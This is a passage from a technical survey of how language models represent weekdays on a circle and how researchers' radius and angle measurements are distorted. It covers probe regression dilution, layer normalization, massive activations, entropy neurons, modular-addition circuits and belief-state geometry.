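The autoencoder could hardly reconstruct "Beatles", the main example, when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, the reconstruction explained more than half of the variation in whether the word was present. Interference from other words improved the result in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Beatles". Similarly, "December" helps reconstruct "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months together almost cancel out.

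The same effect could be large on a weekday ring. Sixteen contributions of 0.05 in random directions have a typical combined length of 0.2, because the combined length grows with the square root of their number. If all sixteen point the same way, the total is 0.8. If a passage names Saturday and is full of words that tend to occur near "Saturday", those words could push the activation outwards along Saturday's spoke. If the passage named Tuesday instead, the same words would pull the activation off Tuesday's spoke and change its angle. Prieto and colleagues note that interference is less well aligned with the signal in texts that break the usual correlations.

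Such a contribution reflects real evidence about the day, so calling it noise would be misleading. But the radius would then partly measure how typical the surrounding words are for that day. The experiments used small networks and do not establish how much of the scatter in a large language model arises this way.

Predicting interference also requires more than the angle between two directions. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines a measure that includes how often two features are active together. For features that are either on or off and have unit-length vectors, it is the cosine between the vectors multiplied by the probability that both are on. Two features that never occur together therefore don't interfere, however similar their directions. To find what disturbs the weekday plane, a researcher would have to look at the features that are active in weekday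 sentences.

### Subtracting matched contexts

Gupta and colleagues measured how far natural text displaces weekday activations. They took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They recorded the activation at the final token in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, used 16,879 excerpts to find the weekday plane and analysed the other 32,799.

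Activations for the same day were widely scattered. Their root-mean-square distance from the day's average was 0.65 ring radii, compared with 0.90 between the averages of neighbouring days. The preceding text could either push the activation in a direction unrelated to the day or move different days in different ways, for example by rotating all of them around the ring.

To separate the two, Gupta and colleagues compared texts that differ only in the day:

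1. Take an excerpt, such as one in which a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson "told reporters on Tuesday".
2. Replace the final word with each of the other six weekdays. This gives seven texts with the same beginning.
3. Run the model on all seven and project the final activations onto the plane.
4. Average the seven positions and subtract this average from each of them.

The algebra explains why this works. Write the position of day d after context c as

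z(c, d) = s(c)·u(d) + b(c) + e(c, d),

where s(c) is the size of the ring in that context, b(c) is a shift common to all seven days, and e(c, d) is whatever remains. The seven vectors u(d) cancel on an evenly spaced ring, so the average of the seven positions is b(c) plus the average of the seven remainders. Subtracting it removes b(c) completely, without the researcher having to know what caused the shift.

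The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii, and the activations formed seven separate clusters, each in the direction of its day. A shift common to all seven days accounted for about seven eighths of the original squared scatter. The subtraction also removes one seventh of the remaining variance by construction, so the day-specific scatter is closer to 0.25. A displacement of 0.23 can change the angle of a point on the ring by at most 13 degrees, and reaching another day's sector takes 26.

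The preceding text therefore mostly moves the whole ring and changes its size somewhat, but the arrangement and orientation of the days stay largely the same. A raw radius in natural text depends heavily on that movement. Two sentences that mention Monday with equal strength can have very different radii if one context shifts the activation outward in Monday's direction and the other shifts it back.

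Matched subtraction gives each context its own centre, which represents the average of seven stated days. Because this centre does not represent the absence of a weekday, the method can't test whether the radius measures presence. The subtraction also removes any evidence about the day that the context contributes equally to all seven variants, including interference from related words. It preserves differences in the size of the ring, s(c), so if some contexts strengthen all seven days, the matched radii will still show it.

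### Does the angle include the time of day?

If the ring represents time continuously through the week, late Monday should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues tested this in Mistral 7B with texts such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the activations at layer 30 onto the plane of the seven unmodified weekdays. "Very early" moved each day towards the previous one, and "very late" moved it towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that the model can represent intermediate times at the expected positions on the ring.

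Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with exact times. Their prompts had the form "It was {time} on {day}.", with 22 clock hours and all seven days. Clock time was the largest source of variation, almost all of it outside the weekday plane. The main direction for the hour was at 88 degrees to that plane, and 99.8% of the variation between the hourly averages lay outside the plane.

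Within the plane, early times moved the activations towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues also found. But clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

A shift common to all seven days can't explain this pattern. It would turn days on opposite sides of the ring in opposite directions, so the average change in angle would be close to zero. The seven-day averages that Gupta and colleagues report were not zero, so the ring did turn slightly. It is still unclear whether the turn has anything to do with time.

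The control prompts suggest that the angle may not reflect the time. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" turned the ring by similar amounts, although they don't describe a time. An angle of a few degrees is therefore weak evidence about the time, even if the angles for early and late phrases fall in the expected order.

A steering experiment tested whether the model uses this angle. The prompts ended just before an hour, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Combining twelve sentence openings with the seven days of the week gave 84 prompts. Gupta and colleagues excluded openings for which the model already strongly favoured one hour. To find the predicted time, they added up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a clock time and took a circular average over the 24 hours.

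They then changed the activation at the weekday token in three ways, using steps of equal length:

| Direction of the change | Effect on the predicted hour |
|---|---|
| Along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day | Less than 0.02 hours, about one minute |
| From "early" to "late", with the part along the ring removed | 1.1 hours later |
| The same direction reversed, from "late" to "early" | 1.8 hours earlier |
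| A random direction at right angles to the ring | Less than 0.03 hours |

Steering off the ring has a large effect, which shows that the weekday token affects the predicted hour and that the change was large enough to alter it. Without this test, the small effect of moving along the ring could have meant that the model does not use the weekday token for this prediction.

The early-to-late direction in this test excluded movement along the ring, but it could still include some movement towards or away from the centre, which would change the radius. That part must be small, since nearly all the variation by hour lies outside the plane, but the experiment did not isolate it.

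Engels and colleagues' observation replicates in a second model, but their interpretation is not supported there. Llama stores usable information about the hour at the weekday token, almost entirely outside the weekday plane. The steering test used Llama, not Mistral, so Mistral could in principle differ. Even if it does, the "rainy" control would still be a problem for reading small angles as times.

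### Why a fitted probe shortens the radius

Noise lengthens the radius in an ordinary projection but shortens it in a circular probe. Least squares minimises the squared distance to the targets, and when an activation is unreliable, a prediction near the average target gives a smaller squared error on average than one at full radius.

Emneby and colleagues give the weight that a least-squares probe puts on each principal component of the activations:

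weight = covariance with the target / variance of the component.

On a ring of radius 1 with evenly spaced days, each coordinate has a variance of ½. Noise adds σ² to the variance of the activations but nothing, on average, to their covariance with the target. The weight is then

½ / (½ + σ²) = 1 / (1 + 2σ²).

Statisticians call this regression dilution. If the noise is as large as the raw scatter in natural text, 2σ² is 0.42 and the weight is 0.70. The average output for Monday then has a radius of 0.70, although the true ring has a radius of 1. With the scatter that remains after matched subtraction, the average output's radius is 0.95.

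There is also an exact result for the individual outputs. In a least-squares fit, the outputs are uncorrelated with the errors in the sense that their products sum to zero over the training data. The squared length of the targets therefore splits into two parts, and since every target has length 1,

average squared output radius = 1 − average squared error.

A probe's typical radius on its own training data therefore measures how well it decodes the day. When 2σ² is 0.42, the probe's outputs have a root-mean-square radius of 0.84, while the same activations have one of 1.19 in the unfitted plane. Two researchers who plotted the same data in these two ways could disagree about whether noisier prompts have longer or shorter radii.

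This especially affects comparisons between layers. If a researcher fits a new probe at every layer and the radius falls, the only change may be that the day became harder to decode. If the researcher instead fits one probe and applies it to a noisier set of prompts, the weights stay fixed and the noise increases the radius.

A radius close to 1 does not prove that a probe is good either. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years in Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 prompts and activations with 4,096 dimensions. The ordinary least-squares probe had an average squared error of 0.07 on a target with variance 1, so its outputs varied nearly as much as the target. To test whether the model used the probe's direction, they replaced one person's value along it with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the second person's. The squared error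 was 13.7, the same as without the intervention.

Dividing by the variance causes this. In a finite sample, every component has some accidental covariance with the target. If the component hardly varies, dividing by its tiny variance gives it a large weight. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which in effect adds a constant to the variance and limits this problem. The ridge probe that worked best in the intervention test had a higher decoding error, 0.25, but it reduced the intervention error to 7.1. A direction trained directly on the results of interventions reduced it to 6.4.

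The added constant also shrinks the outputs further. In this experiment, the model used the direction of the probe with the smaller outputs. Engels and colleagues partly avoided the problem by keeping only the top five principal components, which discards the components that vary least.

### Unequal axes

A plot can also stretch one axis more than the other. The point of the ring at angle α then moves from (cos α, sin α) to (cos α, k·sin α), where k is the ratio of the two scales. The circle becomes an ellipse. Radii range from k to 1, and the angle in the plot, θ, follows

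tan θ = k·tan α.

The largest difference between θ and α is arcsin((1 − k)/(1 + k)), or about 14 degrees at k = 0.6. The radius has two peaks and two troughs around an ellipse, but one of each when the centre is misplaced, so the pattern of the seven average radii can help distinguish the two errors.

Some researchers stretch the plane by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation before plotting, which changes the proportions of any shape that was not already round. Probes can also stretch the plane, because the weight on each axis depends on the noise along that axis. If 2σ² is 0 on one axis and 0.5 on the other, a perfect ring comes out with k = 0.67.

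A probe can also make an elliptical ring in the model's activations look circular. Its targets lie on a circle, so with little noise it will rescale the ring until the outputs are round. For the clock-time prompts that Gupta and colleagues used, the plane came from PCA, which does not fit the data to a circle. The weekday variation along its two axes implies a k of about 0.95, which would change the angle by less than 2 degrees.

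Neuroscience has a similar problem with inverted encoding models, which researchers use to reconstruct a stimulus from recorded brain activity. *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus* shows that the fitted model is fixed only up to a linear transformation, so infinitely many reconstructions fit the recordings equally well. The method also cannot separate the signal-to-noise ratio from the width of the neurons' tuning (the range of stimuli they respond to). The paper recommends estimating the probability of each possible stimulus instead.

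For a weekday ring, the normalised radius and the measured spokes correct most of the distortion. If the axes stretch the ring and the activations by the same factors, a point halfway along Monday's spoke stays halfway along it, so its normalised radius is still 0.5 and its nearest spoke is still Monday's. The correction depends on every activation being stretched by the same factors, and layer normalization breaks this condition because it rescales each activation by its own factor.

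## What layer normalization does to radius and angle

Layer normalization rescales each activation by its own factor, so it can move two activations for "Monday" by different amounts, changing their radii and sometimes their angles.

### The formulas and where they act

Let h₁ to h_d be the d numbers in an activation. Layer normalization computes their mean μ and their standard deviation σ,

μ = (1/d)·Σ hᵢ and σ = √((1/d)·Σ (hᵢ − μ)² + ε),

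where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The output is

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ·(hᵢ − μ)/σ + βᵢ.

The model learns the gains γᵢ and the biases βᵢ during training. GPT-2 uses this version. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which omits the mean and the biases:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ·hᵢ / √((1/d)·Σ hᵢ² + ε).

If we ignore ε and the gains, this is √d·h/‖h‖. Mistral 7B has 4,096 numbers per activation, so normalization gives every activation a norm of 64, whatever its norm was before.

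Each transformer layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the rule for both blocks in the common "pre-norm" design:

new h = h + F(RMSNorm(h)),

where F is the block's computation. The block reads a normalised copy and adds its output to the original, so the residual stream keeps its own norm. One more normalization comes just before the unembedding matrix. Some models differ. According to Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output, while OLMo 2 normalises only the output, so its blocks read the residual stream at its original size.

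In a pre-norm model, doubling an activation leaves the next block's normalized input almost unchanged. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) concludes that the computation depends far more on an activation's direction than on its scale. The activation's norm still has some influence, because adding a block's output turns a longer vector less. Vardhan and Teja (2026) found in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* that changing only the norm harmed some of the behaviour of Pythia models.

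### Mean subtraction, division and gain

Subtracting μ removes the part of the activation that points along (1, 1, …, 1), as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows. This fixed linear projection can flatten a ring slightly, but only if the ring's plane is not perpendicular to that direction. For a randomly oriented plane in the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 numbers per activation, one axis of the ring would typically shrink by about 0.1%.

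Dividing an activation by its size puts it on a sphere of radius √d without changing its direction. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that this is the only step researchers can't merge into the neighbouring weights. Mean subtraction, gains and biases apply the same operation to every activation, but the divisor depends on the activation itself.

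The gains then multiply each coordinate by its own number. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) describes how this stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. The gains can also turn a circle into an ellipse, as unequal axis scales do in a plot.

A real plane usually draws on thousands of coordinates, so the differences between their gains mostly average out. Distortion is greater when a plane depends heavily on a few coordinates with unusual gains. Suppose one coordinate has a gain of 3 and all others have a gain of 1. If that coordinate supplies 10% of the squared length of the plane's first axis and none of the second, the first axis grows by a factor of √(0.9 + 0.1·9) = 1.34, and the largest error in angle is about 8 degrees.

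Srivastava and Kanan examined the gains in 16 open models and looked at Llama 2 7B one coordinate at a time. In that model, about 99% of the gains follow nearly the same curve from layer to layer, which rescales a ring without changing its shape. The remaining 1% deviate strongly. Some are close to zero in every layer, and others are high for the attention block when they are low for the feed-forward block. A ring in a plane that relied on such coordinates would therefore have a different shape in the two blocks of the same layer.

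### From length to share

Projecting the normalised activation onto the plane, before the gains, gives

P(√d·h/‖h‖) = √d·(Ph/‖h‖).

The length of this vector is √d times ‖Ph‖/‖h‖, the share of the whole norm that lies in the plane. This share is the cosine of the angle between the activation and the plane, so it can't exceed 1.

If an activation has a norm of 5 and its projection onto the plane has a norm of 3, the projection's share of the norm is 0.6. If unrelated content then raises the activation's norm to 10 without changing anything in the plane, the share falls to 0.3, and after layer normalization the next block receives the feature at half its former strength.

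The share also changes less and less as the feature grows. In this example the content outside the plane has a norm of 4, since 3² + 4² = 5². If that norm stays fixed, doubling the norm of the projection from 3 to 6 raises the share from 0.60 to 0.83, but doubling it again raises it only to 0.95. Under the rule in which evidence accumulates as an ever-longer vector, a block that reads the sum through RMSNorm therefore receives a compressed version.

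These formulas apply to the radius only if the centre is at zero.

### When rescaling changes the angle

Rescaling an activation preserves its direction from zero, but even a small change of scale can change its direction from a fixed centre elsewhere. If the centre is at (4, 0), an activation at (4, 1) is directly above it, at 90 degrees. Multiplying the activation by 0.9 moves it to (3.6, 0.9). Its angle from zero is still 14 degrees, but relative to the centre it is now at (−0.4, 0.9), an angle of 114 degrees. Its radius from the centre has barely changed, from 1 to 0.98, but its angle has changed by 24 degrees, almost half the angle between neighbouring weekdays.

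For any scaling factor a,

P(a·h − m) = a·P(h − m) − (1 − a)·Pm.

The point keeps its direction from the centre while its distance from the centre shrinks by a factor of a. The point then moves towards zero by a distance proportional to ‖Pm‖. If the plane is perpendicular to the centre's direction, Pm is zero and the angle doesn't change.

Normalization can remove this error or cause it. Dividing by the norm makes two activations identical if they differ only in overall scale, but it gives them different positions in the plane if they started at the same position with different amounts of unrelated content. Comparing the seven weekdays after the same preceding text, as Gupta and colleagues did, also helps. If the seven activations have nearly the same norm, normalization scales them and their average by about the same factor, so the angles around that average stay nearly the same.

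### Norms that grow with depth

The norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer. Researchers noticed in 2023 that it grew roughly exponentially in GPT-2 XL, by about 4.5% per layer. One explanation is that a layer can't easily erase what earlier layers wrote, but can outweigh it by writing something larger.

Newer models also show the growth, at very different rates. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured it over part of each network:

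| Model | Growth over the layers analysed | Growth per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | 11% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 times | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 4.4 times | 33% |

If an early layer writes a weekday ring and later layers don't change it, the ring's raw radius stays constant. But if the activation's whole norm grows 4.4 times, the ring's share of that norm falls to 23% of its original value. A later layer would have to enlarge the ring 4.4 times to keep it the same size in the next block's normalized input. A raw radius that grows with depth is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more confident about the day.

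As an activation's norm grows, its direction also becomes harder to change. A perpendicular update of length 10 turns an activation of norm 20 by 27 degrees, but one of norm 100 by only 6. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) treats this as a waste of the later layers' computation. It proposes networks whose updates do not depend on the norm, and reports norms up to 120 times larger in standard models than in these networks.

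Srivastava and Kanan disagree that growth is a defect. Their method replaces each layer's separate gains with one shared set that varies with depth according to a few learned numbers. At 1.3 billion parameters, it increased the variance of the residual stream by a factor of 4 to 100, which corresponds to vectors 2 to 10 times as long. The model still reached the loss of an ordinary pre-norm model with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute. Two models trained on the same data can therefore have very different activation norms because their architectures differ.

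### A few very large coordinates

In most large language models, a handful of coordinates take extreme values, called massive activations, on a few tokens. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that these values are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical size and occur in fixed coordinates, such as 788, 1384 and 4062 in the Llama model it studied.

Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle layers until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding opposite values. Massive activations occur mostly at the first token of a text and at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. The identity of the first token hardly matters. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of the vocabulary produces massive activations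 in first position.

Layer normalisation can drastically shrink an activation's component in a plane when a coordinate outside the plane is very large. Suppose an activation has a norm of 10 and a share of 0.3 in the weekday plane. If a coordinate outside the plane jumps to 400, the whole norm becomes about 400 and the share falls below 0.01. Sun and colleagues found that the normalised copies of tokens with such large coordinates are nearly identical, even where the original activations differ in their other coordinates. If a prompt begins with "Monday" and has no start marker before it, the weekday may still be in the residual stream but be almost undetectable in the next block's normalised input. Such tokens shouldn't be in the same sample as weekdays from the middle of a sentence.

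Researchers still disagree about how the extreme values arise. Sun and colleagues attribute them to a feed-forward block whose output grows with the square of the input's alignment with one trigger direction. This explanation requires the block's activation function to leave its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that this condition held approximately in only one of six models. They instead identify a single input coordinate as the trigger. In Llama 3.2 1B, it is coordinate 894. This coordinate averages about 8.8 in the normalised copy of an affected token, while the block's output can reach about 400. When they fed the block random numbers, it produced massive activations if the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not if it was in any of the other coordinates they tried.

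Whichever account is right, these norms depend heavily on the architecture. Sun and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters in which the largest value was 3,818. Adding an extra normalization of each block's output reduced it to 520, and the model predicted text slightly better. Baroni and colleagues replaced layer normalization's divisor with a constant in GPT-2 models and continued training. The norm of the first token's activation rises from about 500 to 3,600 in the original GPT-2 Medium but stays between about 300 and 500 in the altered model.

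The extreme values may be useful mainly for training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that they limit the learning signal passing back through tokens that receive a lot of attention, because normalization weakens this signal when the norm is large. A norm can therefore have a function without carrying information about the text to later layers.

### Entropy neurons

The norm can also affect a model's confidence directly. The clearest case is in the last feed-forward block. The block computes a number for each neuron, multiplies it by that neuron's fixed output vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons that have long output vectors but almost no direct effect on the logits. Other researchers had named them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of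 the prediction, which measures how widely probability is spread over tokens.

The mechanism has three steps:

1. The unembedding matrix of the smallest GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen of the 768 independent directions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions.
2. Their output lengthens the activation, so the final normalization divides everything by a larger number.
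3. All the logits shrink by nearly the same factor. The probabilities move closer together, while the order of the tokens stays the same.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the norm, layer normalization halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The raw radius and angle in a plane at right angles to the neuron's output would stay the same, although the model has become much less confident.

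To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test while keeping the divisor of the final normalization at its original value. Keeping the divisor fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. The final normalization accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

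One use of these neurons is to limit confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. During the copy, they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average level in the original passage, and the entropy fell by up to 70%. With natural repetitions, it fell by up to 20%. The neuron slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confident and wrong.

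Baroni and colleagues' altered models use a constant divisor, so a longer activation can no longer shrink the logits, and entropy neurons should stop working. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the altered model's. The altered model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the entropy neurons no longer working is only part of the reason.

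Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found neurons of this type in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, among others. In Llama 3 8B their output vectors were shorter than those of other neurons, so a long output vector doesn't reliably identify them. These neurons can also affect the model's top prediction, since disabling them changed some answers. The prompts contained a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then asked the model to complete the same sentence. Among cases where Phi-1.5 had given neither the true answer nor the false one, 2.5% switched to the false one when these neurons were disabled, compared with 0.3% when random neurons were disabled.

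This evidence concerns the model's confidence in the next token, not its confidence about which day a text refers to. It also concerns the last layer, so it can't explain the radii that researchers measure earlier in the network. But it shows that a model can regulate confidence through the norm of the whole activation, without changing the activation's projection onto the plane where a researcher might look for confidence.

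### Choosing a readout

The table compares three readouts on the earlier example, where the activation is at (4, 1), the centre is at (4, 0) and the norm of the whole activation is 10. To get the radius after normalization, we divide the activation by its norm and use (0.4, 0) as the fixed centre. We leave out the factor √d and the gains.

| Change to the activation | Raw radius and angle | Radius and angle after normalization | Share of norm |
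|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 at 90° | 0.10 at 90° | 0.41 |
| The whole activation doubles | 4.5 at 27° | 0.10 at 90° | 0.41 |
| Unrelated content raises the norm to 20 | 1 at 90° | 0.21 at 166° | 0.21 |
| The distance from the centre doubles | 2 at 90° | 0.20 at 92° | 0.44 |

The raw radius is useful for studying what the residual stream contains, for instance whether "Monday" lies further from the centre in one text than in another at the same layer. It is unreliable when whole activations differ in scale. The normalised radius is better for comparing layers.

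The radius after normalization is useful for studying what the next block receives, where it should include that block's gains. It can't by itself explain why a point moved. In each of the last two rows of the table, it roughly doubles, but the position in the plane changed in only one. A researcher therefore also needs the raw coordinates and the whole norm, and preferably a separate centre for each context.

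The share of norm measures the length of an activation's projection onto the plane relative to the length of the whole activation. It helps compare layers or models with different norms and detect tokens with massive activations. It is a poor measure of distance from a centre that lies far from zero. In the last row, the weekday signal doubles but the share rises only from 0.41 to 0.44, because most of the projection's length comes from the centre.

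## Small networks whose algorithm or uncertainty is known

No one can calculate how confident a language model should be about a weekday in a natural sentence, so researchers have no correct value to compare a measured radius with. Small networks trained on artificial tasks provide one. Researchers have worked out most of the algorithm that connects the radius to the answer in modular addition, and they can calculate the correct belief after every token of text from a hidden Markov model.

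### Averaging two points on a clock

Modular addition wraps around like a clock, where 3 hours after 11 is 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, so that 0 follows 58. The networks learned a vector for each number, and in suitable planes these vectors formed circles. On one circle, the number a lies at

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/59,

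where the frequency k, a whole number, sets how far apart consecutive numbers are.

Earlier researchers had described an algorithm now called the Clock. It multiplies the coordinates of the two input points so that their angles add, and the result always has a radius of 1. Each candidate answer c gets the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum.

Zhong and colleagues found another algorithm, the Pizza, in networks whose attention weights they had fixed so that both inputs counted equally. Such a network starts by averaging the two points:

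(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2)·sin(w(a + b)/2)

The radius is the absolute value of the common factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The same formula applies to an even split between two weekdays because both cases average two points on a circle, but here the network's inputs are not uncertain.

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees. The numbers 1 and 3 average to a point in the direction of 2 with a radius of 0.87. The numbers 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre, with a radius of 0.

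The angle of the average does not identify the sum by itself. The numbers 1 and 11 average to a point in the direction of 12, while 5 and 7 average to a point in the direction of 6, yet both pairs add up to 12. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, some on each side. The network has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the average, which explains the algorithm's name.

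Doubling the angle merges the two sides, because 0 and 180 degrees become 0 and 360. The feed-forward block does this with ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. In the simplest version, the network combines absolute values, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The logits are then

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For the correct answer the second factor is 1, so the correct logit is proportional to the radius. If a 12-hour network multiplied these logits by 10 before the softmax, it would give the correct answer a probability of 60% for 1 + 3, 31% for 1 + 6 and 8%, which is chance level, for 1 + 7.

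In this network, the radius measures only how far apart the two inputs lie on the circle. Because the radius controls how decisive the network's output is, a researcher who plotted radius against output confidence would find a strong correlation and might wrongly conclude that the radius encodes confidence.

### Evidence from the logits

To test the formula, Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed attention to one with ordinary, learned attention. They took all input pairs with the same difference a − b, measured how much the correct logit varied among them, and averaged this over all differences. They divided this average by the variation among all input pairs to get a score called distance irrelevance. The score is near 0 if the logit depends only on the distance between the inputs and near 1 if distance has no effect. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

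They then removed everything except one circle from the number vectors. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance of the logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The Clock formula can score well even on a network that uses the Pizza algorithm, because both formulas contain the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) constructed artificial logits for each algorithm and found that each algorithm's terms explained 81% of the variance of the other's logits.

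With one circle, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs. With three circles, it got 91.4% right and the learned-attention network got 100% right.

The three circles Zhong and colleagues isolated had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The Pizza formula gives these radii for three input differences:

| Difference between inputs | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
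|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

For each difference, the average lies almost exactly at the centre of one circle but has a radius above 0.5 in at least one other. A small radius in one plane therefore doesn't mean the network is uncertain about the answer, because the information may be in another plane.

Several circles also help when the radius is large. On a single circle of 59 numbers, the logits of the correct answer's nearest neighbors are only 0.6% lower than its own, since cos(2π/59) is 0.994. A number next to the correct answer on one circle is usually far from it on another, so adding the logits from all the circles separates them. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed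 for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained followed this pattern. They see the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of one method, in which each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers and the correct answer is in all the groups.

Zhong and colleagues also found that each main circle had a partner circle on which the angles were doubled. Two points on opposite sides of the main circle nearly coincide on its partner, so their average there has almost the full radius. The partner circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy, so they seemed to contribute little.

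### Later analyses of the Clock and the Pizza

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined how fixed-attention networks double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to one direction φ in the plane and writes to the output at the angle 2φ. The sum over many such neurons approximates an integral whose value has twice the input angle. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports the same doubling. Scaling the radius scales the result by the same factor, because ReLU gives twice the output for twice the input.

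The complete logits did not match this account. The Clock formula explained more of their variance (R² = 0.98) than the Pizza formula did (R² = 0.86). Yip and colleagues then split ReLU into a linear part and an absolute-value part. For the absolute-value part alone, the Pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the Clock formula.

Most neurons turned out to respond weakly at twice their main frequency as well, which adds a term proportional to

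−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For the correct answer, this term is largest when the inputs are opposite each other, which is also when the main term is zero. If this term had half the weight of the main term, the correct logit would stay between 0.50 and 0.75 for all input pairs, instead of ranging from 0 to 1. So the radius in the main plane can fall to zero while the output barely changes.

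In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) questioned whether the two algorithms are distinct. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and applied PCA to the pre-ReLU values of all the neurons that shared a frequency. With fixed attention, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the input pairs filled a disc, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. Learned attention gave the same disc, even in a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. With both kinds of attention, the neurons were most active when the inputs were close together on the circle and almost inactive at the centre of the disc. Only a design that received the two number vectors side by side, without adding them, produced a different shape, a torus in four dimensions.

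Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They also found that distance irrelevance does not always separate fixed from learned attention. However, *Grokking Can Be Steered* examined networks that added modulo 31 and found distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. The outputs of these networks were practically pure Clock, since adding Pizza terms to the Clock terms improved the fit to their logits by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits.

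The evidence for a shared disc concerns the first layer and the evidence for a difference concerns the output, so networks can share the disc and still differ in how much their logits depend on the radius.

### A triangle of beliefs

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving between states that the reader can't see and emitting a token at each step. The reader must infer the current state from the tokens. The best inference is a set of probabilities, one for each state, called the belief. The reader updates it with Bayes' rule after every token.

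*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 90% and moves to each of the other two with probability 5%. It then emits the resulting state's own token with probability 85% and each of the other two tokens with probability 7.5%.

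With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the centre for the uniform belief. If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre, the first few updates work out as follows:

| Tokens so far | Belief in states A, B, C | Radius | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 1.58 |
| A | 0.85, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| A, A | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
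| A, B | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0.47 | 1.20 |

A second token can lengthen or shorten the radius, so the radius doesn't measure how much evidence the reader has seen. Over many sequences, the beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

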